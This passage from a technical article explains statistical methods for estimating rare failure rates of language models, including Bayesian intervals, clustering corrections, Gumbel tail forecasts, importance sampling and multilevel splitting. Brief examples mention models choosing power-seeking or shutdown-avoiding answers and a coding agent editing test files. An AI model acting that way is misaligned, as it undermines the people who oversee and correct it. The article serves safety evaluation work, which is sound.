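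Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bowyer and colleagues advise against these intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but for rare failures even several hundred trials are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

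*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example with a true rate of 0.5%. With 591 trials, the 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time, but with 592 trials it does so only 79.2% of the time. The drop comes from samples with exactly one event, which make up about 15% of all samples. The upper limit for these samples is just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592, so their intervals no longer contain the true rate.

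Both papers recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation and never gives impossible values. They find the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary on average. A developer arguing that a model is safe can usually accept the extra width because it makes the claim more conservative.

### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the rate before seeing the data. For a failure rate, the usual choice is a beta distribution with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It acts like $a$ earlier failures in $a+b$ earlier trials. After $x$ failures in $n$ new trials, the average estimate is

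$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

When $x$ is zero, the numerator is just $a$, and it comes entirely from the prior.

A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has $a=b=1$. The Jeffreys prior has $a=b=0.5$, so it adds half a failure and half a success. Its attraction is that it gives consistent answers whether one works with probabilities, odds or some other scale. OpenAI's pre-release forecasts use it to smooth small counts. An informative prior uses outside knowledge. Suppose earlier versions of the coding agent failed about once in 10,000 tasks, and the team counts this as half a failure in 5,000 trials. The three priors give these results after 1,000 new trials:

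| Prior | Mean after 0 failures | 95% upper limit | Mean after 1 failure | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.47% |
| Jeffreys | 0.05% | 0.19% | 0.15% | 0.39% |
| Informative | 0.008% | 0.032% | 0.025% | 0.065% |

The means after a clean test correspond to about 10,000, 5,000 and 830 failures over ten million uses, even though the data are identical in all three cases.

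The informative prior is reasonable only if the new version resembles the old ones, because using it in effect adds 5,000 imaginary trials to the team's 1,000 real ones. If the new version failed ten times in its 1,000 trials, the informative prior would still give a mean failure rate of 0.175%, though it would be more sensible to conclude that the old versions were a poor guide.

Even a prior worth very few trials can have a large effect. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one reacted. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was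 below 0.75%, which is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. With this prior, the upper limit is 0.11%, about one-sixteenth as high.

A prior can carry only as much weight as 28 patients, against data on 167, and still imply roughly even odds that the true risk is below one in 500 million. That is hard to believe of a drug whose predecessor harmed one patient in 670. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) finds the same fault in similar priors. When the prior's average is set to an expected rate of one in 1,000, most of its probability falls near zero, and the resulting 95% intervals often miss the true rate.

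Winkler and colleagues have a good argument against simply using the most cautious-looking number. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gives her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using their average estimate of one in 14,000 gives about 5%. The higher false-positive rate looks cautious but makes a real illness seem less likely. Similarly, if an AI monitor raised its first alarm after thousands of transcripts, assuming the higher rate would make a real incident seem less likely.

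A developer who reports a Bayesian rate based on zero or one event should show it under several priors. With five events, the choice of prior matters less, provided the prior is weak. *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes* shows this in a search for gravitational waves, where changing the prior moved the estimates based on zero or one event strongly towards zero but had less effect on an estimate based on five.

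### One incident against five

Suppose model A has one incident and model B has five, over the same number of sessions and with equally thorough reporting. If the two models had the same underlying rate, each of the six incidents would be equally likely to come from either model, like six tosses of a coin. The chance that at least five would come from B is $(6+1)/2^6$, or 10.9%. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is twice that, 21.9%, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.22.

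The same reasoning gives an interval for the ratio of B's incident rate to A's. *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals* (2009) describes how to find the exact interval for B's share of the incidents and convert each end to odds. B's share is five in six, with an interval of 36% to 99.6%, so its rate could be anything from 0.56 to 236 times A's.

For the p-value to fall below 0.05, the split would have to be at least as uneven as 0 to 6 or 1 to 8. This assumes that both models had equal exposure. If B had twice as many sessions as A, each incident would have a two-thirds chance of coming from B even if the models were equally safe.

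A Bayesian calculation seems to favor A much more strongly. With a Jeffreys prior for each model's rate, there is about a 95% chance that B's rate is higher. This differs from the p-value of 0.22 partly because exact tests are conservative with such small counts, and partly because the p-value counts lopsided splits in both directions. The calculation also assumes that the two rates are independent. Two versions of the same model probably have similar rates, and a prior that reflected this would bring the probability closer to 50%. Someone who must choose between two otherwise identical models should still pick A, but these six incidents don't justify announcing that A is safer.

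Tests that compare two models need to be large. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and analysing the differences, which removes much of the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. The result can still be inconclusive if there are few failures. If only A fails on one prompt and only B fails on five others, the p-value is again 0.22.

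### Failures that come in groups

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the three failures in a million uses came from one user who repeated the same request. The team then has only one independent event to estimate from. If every such user would cause three failures, the interval for the failure rate widens from 0.6–8.8 per million to 0.08–17 per million.

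Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. For groups of $m$ observations,

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if outcomes in the same group are no more alike than outcomes in different groups, and 1 if outcomes within each group are always identical. The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. In Kaur's example, a benchmark consists of families of 25 similar prompts with a $\rho$ of only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 290 independent ones.

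Repeating the same prompt helps even less. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median $\rho$ was 0.74, because models tended to solve a problem every time or never. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the same 99. For the median model, running each problem an unlimited number of times instead of once would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%.

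Clustering also weakens the rule of three. Suppose the coding team's 1,000 clean trials came from running 50 prompts 20 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does. The team has then effectively observed zero failures in 50 trials, so the upper limit is 5.8% instead of 0.3%. For less extreme cases, Kaur advises against putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt, is more suitable.

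Published results don't always give enough detail for such a correction. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's older Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. The failure rate per response, which is the rate users experience, therefore can't be calculated from the published figures.

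Transcripts from the same model also form a group. If a researcher collects 300 transcripts from each of four models to find out whether models with worse safety-test scores misbehave more often, the sample size for that question is four, not 1,200, because there are only four test scores. Even if the models' misbehaviour rates fell in exactly the order that their scores predicted, chance alone would produce that match one time in 24. With more transcripts from each model, the researcher could estimate its rate more precisely, but the sample size would still be four. Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole communities to a treatment. *Randomised and non-randomised studies* points out that with fewer than four communities in each arm of a study, the p-value can't fall below 0.05, however many people live in them.

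The effective sample is larger if the warning sign, such as whether the agent edited a test file, varies from one transcript to the next. The researcher can then compare transcripts within each model and use all 1,200. To estimate an average misbehaviour rate across models in general, the researcher has an effective sample size that depends on $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the 1,200 transcripts give about as much information as 75 independent ones, and a million transcripts from the same four models would give only as much as 80.

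Four models may provide less evidence than four independent ones would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images provide about as much information as three independent ones. The correlation between their answers is 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds high correlations with no clear difference between families. These studies measure wrong answers, so they don't show how strongly misbehaviour is correlated, but they suggest that choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence.

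Hierarchical models can handle several layers of grouping at once by estimating an average rate together with how much prompts, users or AI models differ from it. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray) uses a similar approach when nobody has recorded which prompts belong together, grouping them by similarity of meaning. With only four AI models, however, the data contain little information about how much models differ, so the prior again has a large influence. Validating a risk score by holding out whole models runs into the same shortage of data, because each test adds only one new case.

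## Extrapolating from test failures to failures in wide use

Measuring the rate of a very rare failure by counting can take millions of trials, so researchers have tried two methods that need far fewer. One extrapolates from the queries that came closest to failing. The other measures failures in a version of the model where they are common, then uses the result to estimate the original model's failure rate. Both methods rest on assumptions that a small test can't fully check.

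### What an average hides

A test with one reply per query records only a pass or a fail. The query's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, is more informative, because a query that passed may have had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing or a one-in-five chance. A tester can estimate this probability from repeated replies. If the behaviour is one specific text, the tester can instead calculate the probability directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible text.

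Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. Model X has an elicitation probability of 20% on one query and zero on the rest, while model Y has 0.02% on every query. The average is 0.02% for both models, and asking each query once would turn up a failure about a fifth of the time for either. But anyone who sends X's bad query will get the behaviour about once in five tries, while each query to Y produces it about once in 5,000. If the test had left out X's bad query, it would have found no failures in X.

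Real models also fail only occasionally on many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random replies to each request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of them and Qwen with 64%. The most cautious model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 18%.

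### From the ten highest scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst queries in a large deployment from the worst queries in a small test. They first turn each elicitation probability $p_i$ into a score:

$$\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, 0.1% becomes $-1.93$, 1% becomes $-1.53$ and 50% becomes 0.37. The inner logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities, and the outer one removes the ceiling at 1, so any score a line predicts converts back into a valid probability.

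The next step uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the ordinary values look like. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$,

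$$S(\psi)=1-\exp\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right)\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

The approximation holds for high scores because $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ is almost equal to $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with a negative slope:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They expect this type because of an analogy, not a proof. A language model's prediction error falls in a regular way with more training, and picking the worst of a growing number of queries is a little like training for longer.

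They then fit the line by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The $i$-th highest of $m$ scores has $S\approx i/m$. Finally, they extend the line to the score $Q(n)$ that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S=1/n$ gives

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p(n)=\exp\left(-e^{-Q(n)}\right)$$

(Jones and colleagues print the first formula with the wrong sign before $b$. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give it correctly.)

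For example, suppose a tester has 1,000 queries, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the highest is 1%. Between these two points, $\ln S$ falls from $-4.61$ to $-6.91$ while the score rises from $-1.93$ to $-1.53$, so $a=-5.68$ and $b=-15.58$. For 100,000 queries, $\ln n$ is 11.51 and $Q$ is $-0.72$, which converts to an elicitation probability of 13%.

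| Number of queries $n$ | $\ln(1/n)$ | Score $Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability $p(n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.61 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −6.91 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −9.21 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −11.51 | −0.72 | 13% |

No query in the test failed more than once in a hundred tries, but a deployment a hundred times larger is forecast to include a query that fails about once in eight tries.

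The same line gives the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, the estimate is about one query in 51,000. Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when users ask each query once. They do this by simulating a deployment, taking most of its elicitation probabilities from the test data and the most extreme ones from the line.

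With only ten points, the highest has a lot of influence on the forecast. If the worst query in the example had an elicitation probability of 3% instead of 1%, with the other nine unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 13% to 36%. The forecast is also not an upper limit. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the worst of $n$ queries exceeds $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time, even if the line is exactly right.

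### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving out dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with those of a simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

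Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for the baseline. Many of these probabilities were so small that even a large relative error made little practical difference. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the baseline 72% of the time, which matters because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

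The advantage over the baseline was larger for behaviour frequency. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.04 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5.

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted any that contained a key term. The forecasts of the worst elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

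The second kind of behaviour was choosing a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The queries were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. The average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. The gap was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. There the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline.

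These are good results for such small tests, but the longest extrapolation covered about three orders of magnitude, and the largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues think the method should extend to billions of queries, but they didn't check because generating that many would have been too expensive.

### Importance sampling

The Gumbel method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and these are themselves hard to measure when they are small. One solution is importance sampling. The tester draws replies from a second model, called the proposal, that fails more often than the original, and gives each reply a weight to correct for this. The coding team could correct its audit in a similar way, by counting each randomly chosen transcript 20 times. For $k$ replies $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from the proposal, the estimate is

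$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if not, $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model gives this reply, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the proposal does.

Suppose a model can fail on a query in two ways. It gives bad reply A with a probability of 2 in 100,000 and bad reply B with a probability of 8 in 100,000, so its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A direct sample of 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of containing no failures. Suppose a proposal instead gives A 10% of the time and B 20% of the time. In 1,000 samples, A appears about 100 times, each with a weight of 0.0002, and B appears about 200 times, each with a weight of 0.0004. The weights of all these samples add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

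The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original can, but a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose a different proposal produces A 30% of the time but B only once in a million. Almost every run of 1,000 samples will miss B and give an estimate of 2 in 100,000, which is five times too low. About one run in 1,000 will include B, with a weight of 80, and give an estimate of 8%, which is 800 times too high. The tester would see no sign of the error in a typical run, which contains about 300 failures, all of them A.

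With a well-chosen proposal, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates based on 10,000 direct samples per query. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The gain was largest for the rarest behaviours. They also found that a proposal that fails too readily can increase the error, because its replies no longer resemble the original model's. Their method needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

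Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, drew on methods from statistical physics. Instead of one proposal they used a series of them, each tilted further towards extreme replies:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the property of interest, $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They drew samples by repeatedly rewriting the end of a reply and accepting or rejecting each change, then combined the samples from all the tilts. They tested the method on a very small model trained on children's stories, estimating how often it writes text that is very hard to read.

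With about 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) for each method, tilting gave much narrower intervals in the tails than direct sampling and reached far rarer replies. But some of the tail estimates still changed by almost their full size when Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

### Extrapolating from less safe versions of a model

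A developer often has versions of a model with less safety training, in which failures are common. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blend a model with a less safe version of itself. The blend runs from 0 (the less safe version) to 1 (the original). They measure the failure rate at several blends where it is below 50% but high enough to observe, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time at a blend of 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. The line predicts a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original.

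Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 rollouts (sampled replies). Their method reached the same AUC as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. The thirtyfold reduction in the paper's title therefore applies to ranking the requests, not to the accuracy of the predicted rates. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version they tested used the less safe model itself as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

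*Amplify, Locate, Estimate*, or ALE, does check the rates. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also use a dial $\alpha$ that makes a failure more common, but they grade replies at only one setting, $\alpha_*$. There they measure the failure rate $\hat P_*$ and the slope $\hat s$ of its logarithm, and extrapolate to the setting $\beta$ of the model they care about:

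$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha_*)\hat s}$$

It may seem impossible to get a slope from one setting. But the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, and the researchers can calculate how fast each sampled reply's probability changes as the dial turns. The average over the failures is the slope:

$$\frac{d\ln P}{d\alpha}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ln p_\alpha(x)}{\partial\alpha}\;\middle|\;x\text{ is a failure}\right]$$

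In the main example, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at a setting of 4.5, and the safer model was at $-1$. Over that distance, a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated failure rate. A slope of 1.8 would put the safer model's rate at 6 per million, while 2.0 would put it at 2 per million.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, all from versions of Qwen3-8B writing insecure code. The estimate was within a factor of three in 37 cases. On short expressions, where each failure takes a single form, a tuned version of importance sampling was slightly more accurate but needed about four times as many graded replies. On longer functions, which can fail in several ways, both methods had some bad misses. In these five cases, 1.0 would be a perfect estimate:

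| Directly counted rate, per 100,000 | Failures counted | ALE ÷ counted rate | Importance sampling ÷ counted rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21 | 1.3 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 390 | 20 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 90% |
| 720 | 37 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 100% |

Coverage is the share of the counted failures whose exact code also appeared among the failures at the amplified setting. Importance sampling usually did better than ALE when coverage was high, but its estimates could be far too low or far too high when coverage was low, as with reply B in the toy example. A tester can't calculate coverage without first collecting the rare failures, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. A large gap between the two estimates is at least a warning, and checking for one requires no extra replies because both estimates use the same ones.

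### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score $s$ that measures how close a reply came to failing, and a series of rising levels $L_1,\dots,L_K$, the last of which is the failure itself. With $L_0=-\infty$,

$$P(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model's reply exceeds a very high length limit. The tester samples 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest replies, and uses the length of the shortest of those replies as the first minimum. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts to produce 1,000 new ones, rejecting any change that takes the reply below the minimum and choosing the changes so that prompts keep their original relative probabilities. After four such rounds, the 1,000 prompts represent the most extreme 1 in 10,000.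 If 300 of their replies exceed the limit, the estimate is $0.1^4\times0.3$, or 3 in 100,000. This takes about 5,000 replies. With 5,000 direct samples, there would be an 86% chance of seeing no reply over the limit.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study excessively long and repetitive replies. The method needed as few as 200 replies and no access to a model's internals, so the study could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to unfinished replies, using signals from inside the model to direct more of the sampling to those that look more likely to end in a failure.

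Splitting works well for length because a reply can be halfway to the limit, but an agent's progress toward deleting a customer's records is harder to score. If the score stays flat until the failure happens, splitting has no useful intermediate levels and is no better than direct sampling.

### Curved tails and missing failures

All the extrapolations in this section assume that a pattern measured where failures are common continues where they are rare. Schwarzer and Niekum examine what happens to the Gumbel method when it doesn't. They split the forecast error into parts:

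$$\hat Q-Y=T+C-G+\text{remainder}$$

where $\hat Q$ is the forecast score and $Y$ is the highest score that actually occurs.

$T$ comes from fitting a line to only a few top scores. It is positive on average for almost any test size a developer would choose, so the method tends to overestimate risk. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues found that only about a third of their forecasts were too low. $C$ comes from curvature that the straight line misses. If very high scores are scarcer than the line implies, $C$ pushes the forecast further above the truth, and if they are more common, $C$ offsets some of the overestimate.

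The dangerous part, $G$, appears when the test misses a rare type of query that is much riskier than the rest. Suppose 1 in 30,000 queries is of this type. A test of 1,000 queries has a 97% chance of including none of them, but a deployment of 100,000 has a 96% chance of including at least one. The line may fit the ordinary queries very well and still be far too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum also looked at the tails of four scores, including reply length and toxicity, in a large collection of real conversations. The tails' shapes differed widely between scores and between test sizes, so no single correction would fix the method. They propose training the model to minimise the forecast error, which would make its tail more predictable. In two small experiments, with a language model guarding a password and an agent crossing a grid, this training reduced the forecast error on new data without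 hurting performance on the main task.

An early version of the training often made failures more predictable by making many queries riskier, so the researchers had to block any update that would raise a query's risk. This kind of training also needs examples of the rare failures, so it offers no obvious help with types of failure nobody has thought of.

### Queries, graders and reference values

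Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. A developer can come closer to meeting this assumption by drawing on past conversations, as OpenAI's pre-release forecasts do, but people who want a harmful answer will change their wording until something works. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to trick the target models, and the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19%.

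They then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was an easy test, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and a random split puts versions of the same request in both.

This problem is worse for Eshra and colleagues because their prompts are artificial strings of tokens. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They say the results are useful for comparing models under fixed conditions, but are not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in use.

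The grader that decides which replies are failures also has to be extremely accurate. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the measured rate will be about 100 times too high. Importance sampling can make a false alarm distort the estimate even more. In the toy example with the good proposal, a real failure has a weight of 0.0002 or 0.0004, but an ordinary reply has an average weight of about 1.4. Wrongly flagging one ordinary reply among the 1,000 would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 15 in 10,000.

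Methods that search for extreme scores will also find flaws in the scoring. Many of the "hardest to read" stories that Dorman and colleagues found were a single syllable repeated dozens of times, which their readability formula wrongly scored as very advanced prose.

Finally, researchers need the true failure rate to check whether a method works, but for very rare failures they have only another estimate. Angell and colleagues compared their results with 10,000 direct samples per query. If ten of those samples are failures, the 95% interval for the true rate is 4.8 to 18 per 10,000. They left out queries with no failures among the 10,000, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rarest cases, though they report one probability as low as 5 in a trillion. Reichherzer and colleagues required at least five counted failures for each comparison, and with a count of five, the upper end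 of the interval is about seven times the lower end.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) had much better reference values, based on about 4.3 billion samples from very small models. They estimated the chance that a random input makes one particular token the model's top choice, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At the bottom of that range, even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four events, which gives the reference value a relative standard error of 48%.

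Their results also show that the best method depends on which mistakes matter more. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and gave an estimate of exactly zero, which some standard measures of error can't handle. Parulekar and Liu therefore score an estimate $p$ of a true probability $q$ with

$$B(q\mid p)=\int_q^p\frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when $p$ is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. The two penalties are about equal at $\alpha=1.5$, but at $\alpha=2$ an estimate ten times too low receives nearly five times the penalty of one ten times too high.

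With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, their own splitting method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With heavier penalties for underestimates, an older method did best because it consistently overestimates the smallest probabilities. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the older method, while an auditor choosing which failures to investigate first would be better off with the splitting method, which is less biased.

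## Overfitting when there are more warning signs than incidents

Unlike an estimate of the failure rate, the coding team's risk score requires warning signs. The team has ten candidate signs and only 12 events, so overfitting is a serious danger.

### Why events are the limit

At first sight, 1,200 transcripts look like plenty of data for ten coefficients. But nearly all the information about each coefficient comes from the 12 misbehaving transcripts. With a single yes-or-no sign, the standard error of the log odds ratio depends on the four counts in the table. For the sign "edited a test file", it is

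$$\sqrt{\frac16+\frac1{194}+\frac16+\frac1{994}}=0.58$$

The two sixes account for 98% of the sum. The estimated odds ratio is 5.1, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 16. If the team read ten times as many clean transcripts and found no more misbehaviour, the interval would hardly change (1.7 to 16). If they had ten times as many events and the same clean transcripts, it would narrow to 3.5 to 7.6.

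Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) explain in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that statisticians often take the effective sample size to be roughly the number of events or non-events, whichever is smaller. In a red-team test that succeeds on 90% of attempts, the effective sample size would therefore be roughly the number of failed attempts.

Medical researchers still sometimes choose a sample size by counting patients instead of events. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* describes a study that set its recruitment target at ten patients per candidate predictor. It met the target with 115 patients, but only 18 of them had the muscle loss that the model was supposed to predict. The model had six predictors, so there were three events for each. The researchers acknowledged the mistake and called the model exploratory.

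### The rule of ten

The coding team had meant to follow a rule that requires at least ten events per parameter. Under this rule, they could estimate one coefficient and would need 100 events to estimate all ten.

The rule of at least ten events per parameter comes mainly from simulations that Peduzzi and colleagues published in the 1990s. They found no major problems above ten, but they studied the accuracy of the coefficients more than the accuracy of the predicted risks. Later simulations gave conflicting results. Vittinghoff and McCulloch found severe problems mainly between two and four events per parameter, while Courvoisier and colleagues found substantial problems even above ten.

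van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, traced much of the disagreement to separation, which happens when a predictor splits events from non-events perfectly. The ordinary estimate of its coefficient is then infinite, and the software stops at some arbitrary large number. Earlier researchers had handled such datasets in different ways. In one scenario with four events per parameter, the true coefficient was 1.39. The average error in the estimate ranged from 0.19 to 41, depending only on how the researchers detected and discarded separated datasets. van Smeden and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the rule was weak. They also found that adding non-events reduced the bias somewhat, so events are not quite the only thing that matters.

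*Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* (van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, tested whether events per parameter predict how well a model will work on new cases. It simulated 4,032 scenarios 5,000 times each. Events per parameter explained only 29% to 43% of the variation in the average error of the predicted risks. The total sample size, the share of cases with the event and the number of candidate predictors, which a researcher can usually estimate in advance, together explained at least 93%. However, the event was never rarer than one case in 16, so these results may not hold exactly at a base rate of 1%.

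### A formula for the minimum sample

*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) replaces the rule with three criteria. The sample should be large enough to limit overfitting, to keep the model's apparent fit close to its real fit, and to estimate the overall risk precisely. When events are rare, the first criterion usually requires the most data.

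It uses a shrinkage factor $S$, the number by which one should multiply all the coefficients to correct for overfitting. An $S$ of 1 means no correction, and 0.9 means that the effects are about 11% too large. A simple estimate is

$$S=1-\frac{p}{LR}$$

where $p$ is the number of candidate predictor parameters. $LR$, the likelihood ratio statistic, measures how much better the model fits the data than one that gives every case the same risk. A worthless warning sign still adds about 1 to $LR$ on average, because it matches some events by luck. The fraction $p/LR$ is therefore roughly the share of the model's apparent success that comes from luck.

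The team can't know $LR$ before fitting the model, so Riley and colleagues rewrite it using the Cox-Snell $R^2$, a measure of how much the predictors explain. In the data used to build the model, $LR=-n\ln(1-R^2_{\text{app}})$, where $n$ is the number of cases. This apparent value, $R^2_{\text{app}}$, is too high because of overfitting, and a better guess at the value in new data is $R^2=S\,R^2_{\text{app}}$. Substituting both into the first formula and solving for $n$ gives

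$$n=\frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln\left(1-R^2/S\right)}$$

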